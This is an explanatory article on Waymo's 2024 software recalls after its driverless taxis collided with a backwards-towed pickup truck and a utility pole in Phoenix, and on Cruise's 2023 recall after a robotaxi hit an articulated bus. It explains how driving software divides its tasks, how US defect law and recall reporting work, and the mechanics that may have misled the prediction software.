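# Waymo's software recalls after collisions with a towed pickup truck and a utility pole

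## How a driverless taxi judges the road, and what a software recall is

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and has carried passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, since 2017. In 2024 it recalled its driving software twice. The first recall followed two collisions in December 2023 with the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards through Phoenix. The second followed a collision with a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the notices it sent to the federal regulator, state that nobody was hurt. Waymo had already updated every affected car by the time it filed each notice, so no owner had to bring a car to a workshop.

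Such crashes may have happened because no written requirement covered the situation and the software's training data contained no example of it. This is hard to check because Waymo does not publish its requirements, training data or source code. The public evidence is mostly filings, and understanding them requires knowing how driving software divides up its tasks and what counts as a defect under American law.

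### One parked van

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a car. Waymo's is "Level 4" on the scale of SAE International, an engineering association, meaning that within set conditions it never needs a human to take over.

Suppose that a delivery van is standing at the right-hand kerb, half in the lane, and a driverless taxi comes up behind it at 25 miles an hour. (The van is an illustration, and the four parts described here are the usual textbook ones. Waymo's code may divide the work differently, and developers increasingly train several parts together.)

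Before the trip starts, the company has surveyed the street and stored its lanes, kerbs, signals and crossings in a map. The map includes the lane the van is blocking, but not the van, which was not there on the day of the survey. It also marks the limits of the surface on which the taxi may drive. In its filing on the pole crash, Waymo calls this kind of line a "hard road edge".

Perception is the part that detects objects and estimates what and where they are. In an account of its safety methods, Waymo (2020) lists lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and cameras among the sensors. From their signals, perception describes the van as a box six metres long and two wide, with a position, a direction (up the street), a speed (zero) and a type ("vehicle"). It can also attach other values, such as the "damage score" that Waymo mentions in the pole filing. The filing does not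 define the term, but it apparently means how harmful it would be to hit the object.

Prediction estimates where other road users will move in the next few seconds. It might give the van a 95 per cent chance of standing still and a few per cent chance of pulling out. Planning then chooses the taxi's path and speed. It scores options (stopping behind the van, creeping forward, moving half a lane to the left) for collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and progress, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. The cycle repeats several times a second, so a mistake that lasts only one cycle usually does no harm.

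| Part | An error | What a bystander would see |
|---|---|---|
| Map | A new traffic island is missing | The taxi swings round the van and runs onto the island, unless perception picks it up in time |
| Perception | The van's box is half a metre too narrow | The taxi passes at normal speed and breaks the van's mirror |
| Prediction | The van gets a high probability of driving off | The taxi keeps its speed towards the van and brakes late |
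| Planning | The scoring gives too little weight to clearance | The taxi passes at normal speed and breaks the van's mirror |

The perception error and the planning error both break the mirror, and a bystander, a police officer or a journalist with a video cannot tell which one occurred. Identifying the error requires the car's internal logs. Waymo holds those, so public knowledge of what went wrong inside the software depends heavily on what the company chooses or has to disclose.

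Blaming a single part can also mislead. An error in one part often does no damage because another part makes up for it. Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold at once for the pole crash to happen. They concern the map, the damage score, the intended path and the absence of other objects nearby.

### Requirements, and the conditions in which they hold

A requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must do. An invented example is "The taxi shall pass a standing vehicle with at least 60 centimetres of clearance, or stop." *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the company handles requirements. Subject experts write them, and each one has explicit, measurable checks. If a requirement has not passed its checks, staff assess the remaining risk and track it if it is above "Very Low". The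 process assumes that the list will have gaps, since experience on the road can lead to new or changed requirements.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system (ADS) is designed to work, meaning the places, roads, weather and times of day. Waymo uses almost the same definition as *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The definition comes from SAE. Part of an ODD is an area on a map, and Waymo's system accepts no route that leaves it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the ODD in that state, most recently in November 2025. Waymo sent the record of that approval to the state's utilities commission with a written statement and a map.

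An ODD defines driving conditions only broadly. If it includes an ordinary Phoenix street, it also includes more or less anything that turns up there, whether or not an engineer anticipated it. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who build such systems and found that they struggle to specify perception in advance. They often fall back on ODDs and scenarios, which are descriptions of particular traffic situations. Specifying rare cases was among the difficulties they reported.

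### Why examples act as requirements

*Learned* components, which take their behaviour from recorded examples, do jobs for which nobody has a full written specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) raises the question of what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. (ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards from failing electrical and electronic systems.) An engineer can write "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but that doesn't define which patterns of pixels and laser returns amount to a pedestrian.

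Developers fill the gap with examples. People label pedestrians in a large number of recordings, and a learning algorithm adjusts the component until its output matches the labels. For prediction the labels come almost free, because a recording of traffic also contains what each vehicle did next. Nobody writes down what a towed truck does. The tows in the recordings define it. If in all of them the towed vehicle trails straight behind the towing one, then "towed vehicles trail straight behind" is in effect the requirement that the component has learned to meet, although no engineer wrote it and perhaps none noticed it. (This again is an illustration. Nobody outside Waymo knows which tows its data contained.)

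*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls training data in this role an "implicit specification". According to the 2017 analysis, a set of examples is always an incomplete specification. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify each component's behaviour fully and then verify the component against that specification. A trained component is almost bound to be correct on its own training examples, so successful training verifies very little. Test examples from the same collection have much the same gaps.

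I would not say that the data are the only requirement, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* does not say so either.

Developers can specify the data themselves, including how many examples of towed vehicles they need and at what angles, and check the collection against that specification. They can also add hand-written rules on top of a learned component, such as a rule against driving into space that any solid object occupies. The requirements as a whole can therefore cover a case that the examples miss. But *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), another interview study, found no common approach in the industry to specifying data or their labels. In its 2024 letter to Waymo, NHTSA defined the system under investigation as software, hardware, data and anything else that contributes to the driving.

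### Hazards when nothing has broken

In the van example, the taxi can break the mirror even when every sensor, wire and chip works exactly as built. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard, which ISO 26262 was not made for, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The standard deals with unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, if the developers never stated the right behaviour for some situation, or in performance, if the system is not good enough to deliver the behaviour they stated. It may stay harmless for years until a *triggering condition*, such as an odd object or angle, leads to dangerous behaviour.

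ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Known hazardous scenarios require a fix or a restriction on where the car may drive. Developers have to search for the unknown ones, and they can't prove that they have found them all. Favarò and colleagues use the same vocabulary when they list malfunctions, functional insufficiencies and "insufficiency of specification" among the causes of hazards that Waymo's analyses look for. They suggest judging how much remains unknown by how often new scenarios with a high potential for injury still turn up. They leave out the numerical targets, so an outsider can learn what kinds of evidence Waymo weighs before a release but not how good that evidence has to be.

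### What counts as a safety defect

Under American law, a vehicle or piece of equipment is subject to recall if it fails to comply with a federal motor vehicle safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The federal standards cover features such as brakes, lamps and glazing, but none specifies how an ADS must drive. Work on such requirements has only started. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for behaviour on the road, and Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that is to gather data for the first performance standards.

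Both Phoenix recalls were therefore based on a "defect". Calling the software defective was a judgement about how likely a collision was and how bad it could be, since the software had not broken a fixed limit.

Waymo recalled the driving system rather than the car. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) classes an automated driving system (ADS), including its software, as "motor vehicle equipment", and Waymo's filings accordingly recall its "5th Generation" ADS with software from before a certain date. The recall for the towed truck collision covered 444 units, and the recall for the pole collision covered 672. Waymo reported the defect in 100 per cent of the units in both recalls. Every copy of a software release is the same, whereas a casting fault may affect only some of the axles in a recall.

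### From a crash to a recall report

NHTSA learns of most crashes through its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, which requires named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the second amended version, which took effect on 15 May 2023 and so applied to all three Phoenix collisions. The third, in effect since 16 June 2025, gives companies five calendar days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or, for an ADS, a vehicle that had to be towed away. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. The order applies when the ADS was in use at any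 point from 30 seconds before the crash.

These reports give NHTSA leads but do not establish whether a defect exists. The public also sees less of them than the agency does, because a company may claim confidentiality for the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

Waymo handles crashes through its Field Safety process, which covers problems discovered after a release. As Waymo described the process in 2020, employees, riders, suppliers and the public can raise concerns, and engineers on call around the clock can take all or part of the fleet off the road. A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams decides what needs analysis and action. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product, sits above the committee and, according to the 2024 filings, decides whether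 to submit a recall report.

Under Part 573 of the federal vehicle rules, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days after it, or the head of NHTSA, has determined that the defect is related to safety. The first report must name the manufacturer, identify the affected vehicles or equipment and how they differ from the rest, and describe the defect and its risk. The manufacturer may provide the number of units, the estimated share with the defect, a chronology of the main events and the plan for the remedy later if they are not yet available. In both Phoenix filings, Waymo entered "NR", not reported, in the field for the cause. The filings describe the circumstances in which the software went wrong but do not explain how the fault arose.

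For the towed truck, Waymo finished updating its cars on 12 January 2024, and on 7 February its Safety Board decided to issue a recall (the year is given as "2023" on the form, clearly an error). NHTSA's letter of acknowledgement (2024) dates the report 13 February, four working days after the decision. The form is dated 16 February, possibly because it is a later version. For the utility pole, the board decided on 5 June 2024, the last cars had the new map by 6 June, and Waymo filed its report on 10 June.

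A recall is separate from the repair, and the rule allows a manufacturer to fix a fault before filing the paperwork. The five days for filing run from the manufacturer's determination that there is a defect. An ordinary carmaker must also write to owners, because only they can bring the cars in. Waymo owns every affected car and could install the remedy itself, so it had to notify only the regulator.

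Passengers are surely better off when the fix comes first, but this order gives the company considerable control over when the public record appears. In a later recall over collisions with gates and chains, Waymo had the improved software in its whole fleet by 26 December 2024, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 1 May 2025, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The board can also decide quickly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that it decided on a recall four days after a car had driven into a flooded section of road.

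It is unclear how far the rule was written with such a fleet in mind. Part 573 applies to vehicles and equipment "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", and one could argue that a taxi Waymo owns and operates never leaves its control. NHTSA takes the broad view that the safety law covers ADSs on public roads, including prototypes. Waymo called the February 2024 filing a "voluntary recall report" in a public statement quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, but in the filing itself it said the purpose was to fulfil "relevant notification obligations". "Voluntary" here may mean only that NHTSA had not ordered the recall, which is how carmakers commonly use the word.

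## The towed pickup truck in Phoenix, December 2023

On Monday 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards through Phoenix. The tow truck drove in the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, but the pickup hung out to the right, partly in the traffic lane beside it. A driverless Waymo came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another driverless Waymo hit the same pickup in the same way.

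Nearly all the detail comes from Waymo's own recall report (number 24E-013), its public statement, and the two crash reports it had to file under NHTSA's Standing General Order.

### Two collisions in two minutes

NHTSA removes the day and street names from crash reports before publishing them, so readers have to match Waymo's two reports by their descriptions. In *Report 30270-7013* (2024), the car was driving south in the left of two lanes, with a centre turn lane to its left, when it came up to "a pickup truck being towed backwards and at an angle". In *Report 30270-6878* (2023), the car was driving east on a road with the same layout. Waymo also says in the 2023 report that another of its cars had hit the pickup several minutes earlier.

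| | Southbound car | Eastbound car |
|---|---|---|
| Reported time | 10:25 | 10:27 |
| The Waymo's own speed | 35 mph | 23 mph |
| Place | Street, not at a junction | Junction |
| Weather | Clear | Clear |
| Inside the operational design domain (ODD) | Yes | Yes |
| Type of report | Monthly, filed in January 2024 | Five-day, filed in December 2023 |

The reported speeds of 35 mph in the southbound collision and 23 mph in the eastbound one are the Waymo cars' own speeds, as defined in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data fields. The tow truck was travelling the same way, so the vehicles met at lower speeds, which is consistent with nobody being hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes both contacts as occurring at "low relative speeds", without giving a number, so the tow truck was presumably travelling not much slower than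 the Waymo car in each collision.

The clock times are less certain. The field in NHTSA's form is for local time, but Waymo's narratives give the same times as Pacific Time, and Phoenix is an hour ahead of California in December. The collisions may therefore have happened at 11:25 and 11:27 Phoenix time. Either way, they were about two minutes apart, which is short for "several minutes" but long enough for the tow truck to travel about a mile.

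In that mile the tow truck changed direction from south to east, most likely by turning left, since three right turns would probably have taken more than two minutes. It then drove on in the turn lane of the next road, with the pickup still sticking out on the same side. An ordinary trailer that swings out of line straightens within a few metres, but this pickup was still at an angle after going round a corner and being hit by a car.

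Waymo writes that the tow truck did not pull over or stop after the southbound collision. The Drive's *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* says the tow truck "reportedly" fled the scene, but the driver might not have noticed a light bump at the far end of his load. The Autopian's *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards*, a critical article on a site for car enthusiasts, adds that the driver stopped after the eastbound collision. Waymo's documents do not mention that stop, but they record that the Phoenix police were investigating the eastbound collision and that a tow truck took one of the vehicles away because of it. Waymo does not specify which vehicle, though the pickup was already being towed when the collision happened.

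One collision had to be reported within five days because it involved a tow-away. The southbound collision happened at a higher speed but only had to be included in the monthly batch of reports. The Autopian, citing TechCrunch, says the damage in both collisions was minor and affected bumpers and a sensor.

Waymo uses the word "improperly" for different things in its two main accounts. In the recall report, it describes the tow truck as "improperly traveling straight" in the turn lane. In its public statement, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), it describes the pickup as "improperly towed", a criticism of how the pickup was attached or pulled. Both criticisms may well be fair, but a driverless car has to cope with other people's bad driving, and Waymo did not claim that the scene lay outside the conditions the car was designed for (its ODD). Waymo in fact reported on the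 form that each car was inside its ODD from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it.

### Why the pickup stayed at an angle

Waymo wrote in its recall report that the software could malfunction behind a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle applied". This kept the towed vehicle at an angle to the towing vehicle, "persistently not tracking" behind it.

The pickup was being towed backwards, with its tail towards the tow truck. Tow trucks commonly lift one end of a vehicle and let the other end roll, so the pickup's front wheels, which steer, were presumably on the road. If a pickup is parked with its wheels turned and the steering lock engages, or if nobody ties the steering wheel straight before the tow, the front wheels will push the trailing end to one side for the whole journey.

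Simple geometry gives how far the pickup sits to one side, if the tow truck drives straight at a constant speed, the pickup pivots freely at the point of attachment, and its tyres roll without sliding sideways. The calculation uses the steer angle, *d*, and the distance from the point of attachment to the axle on the road, *L*.

1. Once the pickup has settled, it no longer rotates. Every point of a rigid body that does not rotate has the same velocity, so the rolling wheels travel straight down the road, exactly like the tow truck.
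2. A wheel that does not slide can only travel in the direction in which it points. The rolling wheels must therefore point straight down the road.
3. The wheels make an angle *d* with the pickup's body. If the wheels point down the road, the body must be at the angle *d* to the road.
4. A body of length *L* at the angle *d* puts the trailing axle a distance of *L* sin *d* to one side.

Waymo doesn't give the pickup's angle or model. A reasonable value for *L* is 3.7 metres, about the wheelbase of a full-size pickup. In the table, I also estimate how far the pickup's outermost corner would reach into the next lane, assuming lanes 3.6 metres wide, a tow truck in the middle of the turn lane, and a pickup two metres wide whose bumper is 0.9 metres beyond the axle.

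| Steer angle | Trailing axle out of line by | Corner reaches into the next lane by |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.6 m | 0 m |
| 20° | 1.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 1.9 m | 1.4 m |

The Jaguar I-Pace, the model Waymo was using, is about 1.9 metres wide, which leaves about 85 centimetres on either side in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane. It would barely clear a pickup angled at 20 degrees. At 30 degrees, its front left corner would hit the pickup, and that is where both Waymos were hit. This suggests the pickup was at an angle of 20 degrees or more, though the figure would change if the tow truck or the Waymo was slightly off centre.

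The geometry also explains why the pickup kept its angle after a turn and a collision. Let *a* be the angle between the pickup's body and the road at a given moment, and *v* the speed of the tow truck. On a straight road, the condition that the wheels do not slide gives

d*a*/d*t* = −*v* sin(*a* − *d*) / (*L* cos *d*).

The angle *a* falls when it is larger than *d* and rises when it is smaller, so the body always returns to the angle *d*. A small deviation shrinks by almost two thirds every *L* cos *d* travelled, which is about 3.5 metres at a steer angle of 20 degrees. At 10 metres per second (22 mph, close to the speed of the eastbound Waymo), if a push changed the pickup's angle, the change would almost disappear after one second.

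An ordinary trailer obeys the same equation with *d* = 0, so it returns to its place directly behind the towing vehicle. For software that tracks traffic, a trailer is therefore normally out of line only temporarily, at the end of a turn or swerve. Waymo's repeated use of "persistent" and "persistently" seems to refer to this difference.

### What the software may have forecast

According to the recall report, the software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". In the statement, Waymo attributes this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo thus describes a fault in prediction and does not suggest that the cars failed to detect the pickup. It does not say what motion the software predicted, so The Drive's account, that the car misread the pair's direction of travel, goes further than the filing. The calculations below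 also go beyond it. They are only an illustration, based on textbook mechanics and not on knowledge of Waymo's code.

A car cannot move sideways. Textbook models of a car's motion assume this by having the rear axle move along the car's long axis and letting the car change direction only by steering. This is very useful for prediction because a car that is about to change lanes turns its nose a little before it has moved far to the side, so a predictor that uses the direction the car's body points can forecast the lane change early.

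The same assumption fails badly for the pickup. Its trailing end was out to the right and its leading end was behind the tow truck, so its long axis pointed forwards and to the left, towards the turn lane. Suppose the pickup was moving at 10 metres per second, with its long axis 20 degrees to the left of its direction of travel. A predictor that assumes motion along the long axis would give it a leftward speed of 10 × sin 20°, or 3.4 metres per second, when its true sideways speed was zero. After half a second, the forecast would place the pickup 1.7 metres further left, entirely inside the turn lane and out of the Waymo's way, so the Waymo would not appear to need to slow down.

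A single mistaken forecast that the pickup was about to leave the lane would do no harm, but the pickup's angle did not change, so each new forecast would repeat the error.

The warning would come late, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the Waymo approaches the pickup at a relative speed of 2 metres per second, positioned so that the left 30 centimetres of its front would hit the pickup. At a false drift of 3.4 metres per second, the forecast moves the pickup clear in 0.09 seconds, so it shows a collision only when the Waymo is less than 0.09 seconds and 18 centimetres away. If planning also requires 60 centimetres of clearance, the warning comes 0.26 seconds ahead, at a gap of 53 centimetres. Hard braking (5 metres per second squared) would use up 40 of those centimetres, and each tenth of a second before the brakes act would use up another 20. The Waymo might just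 stop in time or might touch the pickup very gently.

One objection to this example is that the Waymo's lidar and radar measurements should have shown that the pickup was moving straight ahead. Even a simple forecast in which every object keeps its current velocity would have been correct. The long-axis error therefore requires an extra assumption, that the software gave the pickup's orientation more weight than its measured motion. That isn't far-fetched, because tracking software often combines raw measurements with a model of how cars move, and the model can pull the estimated velocity towards the long axis.

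Much the same result would follow if the software did recognise the pair as a tow truck and its load, but forecast that the load would fall in behind the truck, as a trailer with straight wheels does. At 10 metres per second, the forecast would move a pickup angled at 20 degrees from 1.3 metres out of line to about 0.1 metres in one second, and would again show the lane as free. This version fits Waymo's wording somewhat better, which stresses that the pickup was not tracking behind the towing vehicle. A learned component would also make this error if every towed vehicle in its training data trailed straight. Still, Waymo's wording describes the scene in which the software made its error and doesn't identify the error itself.

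The software probably didn't take the pickup for oncoming traffic, even though the pickup was facing the Waymo. A car that forecasts a head-on collision in its own lane should brake hard, and Waymo doesn't mention hard braking. The forecast must have shown enough free space for the car to keep going. Cruise, another operator of driverless taxis, had trouble in March 2023 with a different vehicle made of two hinged parts, an articulated bus.

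Software could also look for signs of either error sketched here. A forecast that is wrong by a metre or more, in the same direction, many times in a row suggests that the model behind it does not suit the object. The Autopian mentions a related Waymo paper, *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, on using machine-learning models to detect surprising behaviour in traffic. Neither the recall report nor the statement indicates whether the cars in Phoenix ran any such check, or what they would have done with the result. Slowing down behind an object that repeatedly moved differently from the forecast would have been sensible, and it would not have required an engineer to anticipate towed pickups.

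### From the collisions to the recall

Waymo told the Phoenix police and the Arizona Department of Public Safety about the collisions on the day they happened. It first discussed them with NHTSA on 15 December. On 20 December, nine days after the collisions, it began installing new software and spoke to NHTSA again. The whole fleet had the update by 12 January 2024.

The talks continued after the repair was complete, on 17 January, 5 February and 7 February. Waymo reports that its own analysis in these weeks confirmed that the collisions were of low severity and that such an encounter was exceptionally unlikely. Although that analysis alone would hardly suggest a recall, the Safety Board decided on one on 7 February, the day of the last discussion. Waymo explains the decision by the "unique characteristics of these collisions" and writes that it "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA",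 but does not reveal what those points were. The dates suggest but don't prove that the agency wanted a recall more than the company did.

Waymo also faced outside pressure. Hope (2024) notes in *Two Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Crashes Lead to Software Recall* that this was Waymo's first recall and that it came after the fall of Cruise, which critics had accused of not being open about an October 2023 accident in San Francisco. In Hope's view, Waymo was understandably keen to show that it had followed the correct procedures. A company in that position has good reason to report promptly and to describe the fault as narrowly as it can.

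The day after NHTSA received the recall report, it replied with a letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), in which it twice demanded an amended version. The agency wanted the name and description of the faulty component, and an explanation of how the recalled systems differed from others and how Waymo had worked out which ones were affected. The version NHTSA now keeps on file contains this information, which almost certainly explains why it is dated 16 February, three days after the original filing.

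NHTSA's public summary is also broader than Waymo's description. The agency wrote that the systems "may inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle" and left out the steered axle, the persistent angle and the failure to track behind the tow truck. Anyone who reads only the summary will think the software had trouble with towed vehicles in general, which Waymo never conceded.

The recall report says only that a new software release contained the remedy. The Autopian assumes that Waymo has "stuck that in the training files", meaning that it added the incident to its training data. Waymo could equally have changed its model of how towed vehicles move, given measured velocity more weight, or written a rule that keeps the car well back from any towed object. These repairs differ in what else they would fix. More recordings of pickups at an angle might help only in that situation, while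 a greater distance from all towed objects would help even when the forecast is still wrong. Outsiders can't tell which repair Waymo chose, so they can't infer from the remedy whether the original gap was in a requirement, in the data or somewhere else.

Waymo stresses in its statement that it never interrupted its taxi service. The Autopian questions that decision, saying a company might consider shutting down its service until it has a fix when two of its cars crash in the same way within minutes. Every driverless Waymo had the old software for nine days, and some still had it for another 23. But a second tow of the same kind was unlikely in so short a time, and stopping the service would have sent passengers to other cars, which carry their own risks. Waymo could also have taken a temporary measure, such as having its cars avoid tow trucks for a month, but neither the recall report nor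 the statement mentions one.

The crash reports were of little use to the public in the meantime because NHTSA releases them in monthly batches. Based on the release dates in its guide, the report on the eastbound collision could have appeared no earlier than 16 January, and the report on the southbound collision no earlier than 15 February, two days after Waymo filed for the recall and published its own account.

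### How rare and how mild

Waymo calls the encounter "exceptionally rare" but gives no rate, and the ten million driverless miles cited in its statement are not enough on their own to calculate one. The recall covers systems produced from 17 March 2022 onwards. If the fault was there from the start, the cars drove with it for almost 21 months before the two collisions, which somewhat supports Waymo's claim.

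The Autopian's editor takes the opposite view in a note to the article. He argues that no human driver would have been confused, because everyone has seen towed cars and understands how they move without having to calculate it. He says of "edge cases", the industry's term for rare and odd situations, that "really they're just cases", and that things like this happen on the roads every day.

Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the event. Vehicles are often towed backwards, but it is much less common for one to have its front wheels turned and stick out across two lanes while a Waymo is coming up behind. Waymo defines the defect by all of these conditions, and each added condition makes the event rarer. This narrow definition is right only if the software coped with all similar cases, such as a caravan swaying in the wind or a long load overhanging to one side, and Waymo does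 not discuss those cases.

The editor has a good case about the pickup itself. A person driving behind it would not need to understand the steered axle, only to see that the pickup was in the lane and staying there. But this doesn't show that people are safer drivers overall, and a reader objected below the article that people crash all the time in ordinary situations. Waymo cites its own research, in which its cars had fewer police-reported and injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities. A fleet can have fewer crashes than people do and still have some that an attentive person would easily have avoided.

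The two collisions, two minutes apart, involved the same pickup, so they count as only one example of such a tow and don't show that such tows are common. They are much better evidence of how reliably the software failed in that situation. Waymo reported that two cars came up behind the pickup in the lane it was blocking, and both hit it. (Other Waymos may have passed it safely, which the company would not have had to report.) Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars shared the same faulty software, so after the southbound collision there was every reason to expect another if a second car met the pickup.

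Waymo's argument about severity is harder to accept in full. Both collisions were mild because the tow truck was moving nearly as fast as the Waymos, but nothing in the description of the defect guarantees similar speeds. If the tow truck had been crawling along the turn lane at 10 mph while a Waymo approached at 35 mph, the relative speed would have been 25 mph instead of, say, 5 mph, and the energy of the impact about 25 times as high. If the software assumed motion along the long axis, the forecast would still have shown a clear lane until roughly the last half-second, far too late to brake from that speed. Other safeguards in the car might have activated sooner. But whether the fault itself, and not just these two collisions, was of low severity depends partly on how fast tow trucks usually drive.

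NHTSA did not list the pickup collisions when it opened a wider investigation of Waymo in May 2024, but the investigation did cover towing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) includes a video from 13 May, four months after the update was complete, in which a Waymo in Phoenix repeatedly leaves its lane while following a towed tree. In June NHTSA asked the company how its system accounts for normally stationary objects that are moving, such as things towed in a trailer.

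## Cruise's collision with an articulated bus, March 2023

Almost nine months before the pickup collisions, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. This is the most similar published case to the pickup collisions, and Cruise explained its error in more detail than Waymo later did.

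### What happened on Haight Street

The collision happened on Thursday 23 March 2023. According to The Robot Report (2023), the car had no driver or passengers. The bus pulled out of a stop into the lane ahead of the car and then halted. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, writes in the blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. Vogt mentions minor damage to the car's front fender, while Claims Journal (2023) calls the damage to the car moderate. According to a filing with California cited by Claims Journal, the car struck the bus's rear bumper on Haight Street.

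Vogt describes the bus's behaviour as "reasonable and predictable". Waymo, by contrast, criticised the way the pickup was being towed.

The impact speed of 10 mph gives a rough idea of how late the car braked. If the bus was stationary and the car was braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared, it needed about two more metres to stop. If it was initially travelling at 15 to 20 mph, which is a guess, braking a fifth to a third of a second earlier would have avoided the collision. If it braked half as hard, the extra distance and time both double. The delay was probably short, but in city traffic half a second can be enough to cause a collision.

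### The hidden front section

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA as recall 23E-029, and the blog post together give this sequence:

1. As the bus pulled out, the car's ADS detected both sections and recognised that the bus could bend.
2. The bus moved into the car's lane, and its rear section completely blocked the car's view of the front section.
3. Within a few seconds, the bus began to slow down close to the car.
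4. The ADS wrongly concluded that the hidden front section was still moving forward, and predicted that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car reacted to this prediction instead of to what the rear section was actually doing, and so it braked too late.

Each assumption behind the prediction is sensible in other situations. Driving software should keep estimating the positions of hidden road users, such as a cyclist passing behind a parked van. Predicting the path of an articulated bus's rear from its front is also useful when the bus turns a corner. But the software gets no new measurements of a hidden object, so its estimate may be badly out of date after a few seconds.

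An example with invented numbers shows how the error grows. Suppose the bus is travelling at 6 metres per second (13 mph) and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops after three seconds. At each moment, the software forecasts how far the rear section will travel in the next two seconds. One forecast assumes the hidden front section continues at its last observed speed and takes the rear with it. The other assumes the rear section continues at its own measured speed.

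| Time since the bus began braking | Distance it really covers in the next 2 seconds | Forecast from the hidden front | Forecast from the visible rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| 1 s | 4 m | 12 m | 8 m |
| 2 s | 1 m | 12 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | 0 m | 12 m | 0 m |

Both forecasts are too long at first because neither allows for braking. The forecast from the rear section then becomes accurate, while the forecast from the front section gets worse until the bus has stopped. The real software cannot have erred this persistently, since the car did begin to brake. Cruise does not explain what finally triggered the brakes.

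The joint lets the bus bend but hardly lets it stretch, so on a straight road both sections must travel at almost the same speed. When the lidar and radar measured the rear section slowing down, those measurements therefore applied to the front section too. The software correctly treated the two sections as connected, but it inferred the rear section's motion from the front section, which it could not observe, when it should have done the reverse.

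Cruise lists the initial detection of both sections among the conditions for the fault. If the car had come up directly behind the bus and never detected the front section, it might have treated the rear as an ordinary vehicle and stopped in time. (This is an inference from Cruise's conditions and not something the company states.)

*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, gives a different account. She writes that Cruise blamed a model that guessed the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that the model rejected correct lidar data. Cruise's filing and blog post contain neither claim, and the claim about normal bus dimensions is hard to reconcile with Vogt's statement that the car had recognised that the bus could bend. Cummings may have known more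 than the public did, but she gives no source. Her point about the lidar is closer to Cruise's account, in which the prediction also outweighed what the sensors could measure. She adds that the crash surprised experts, many of whom had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with lidar, radar and cameras.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. Its cars were already meeting articulated buses in San Francisco every day, and the buses had not changed. An older release may have handled the scene correctly, perhaps with a cruder model of the bus. The crash therefore doesn't fit well with Cummings's treatment of it as a lesson in "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate because the world around it changes, for instance when a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

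### The update and the recall

Cruise had a team investigating within an hour of the collision and reported it to NHTSA the next day. By 25 March, two days after the collision, Cruise had written and tested an update and installed it on every car. On 29 March it decided to file a recall report, which it submitted on 3 April. The recall covered 300 systems.

Cruise does not say what it changed in the software and describes the update in its recall report only as "a new release". Vogt writes that the engineers set out to significantly improve performance near articulated vehicles, which sounds broader than a patch for one scene, and that tests indicated the same problem would not recur. The recall covers all versions of the January release but only the earlier versions of a February release, so the repair was apparently a revision of software that Cruise was already using. That would explain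 how quickly Cruise made the repair, and it suggests a fairly small change, such as giving more weight to the rear section's measured speed once the front is out of view.

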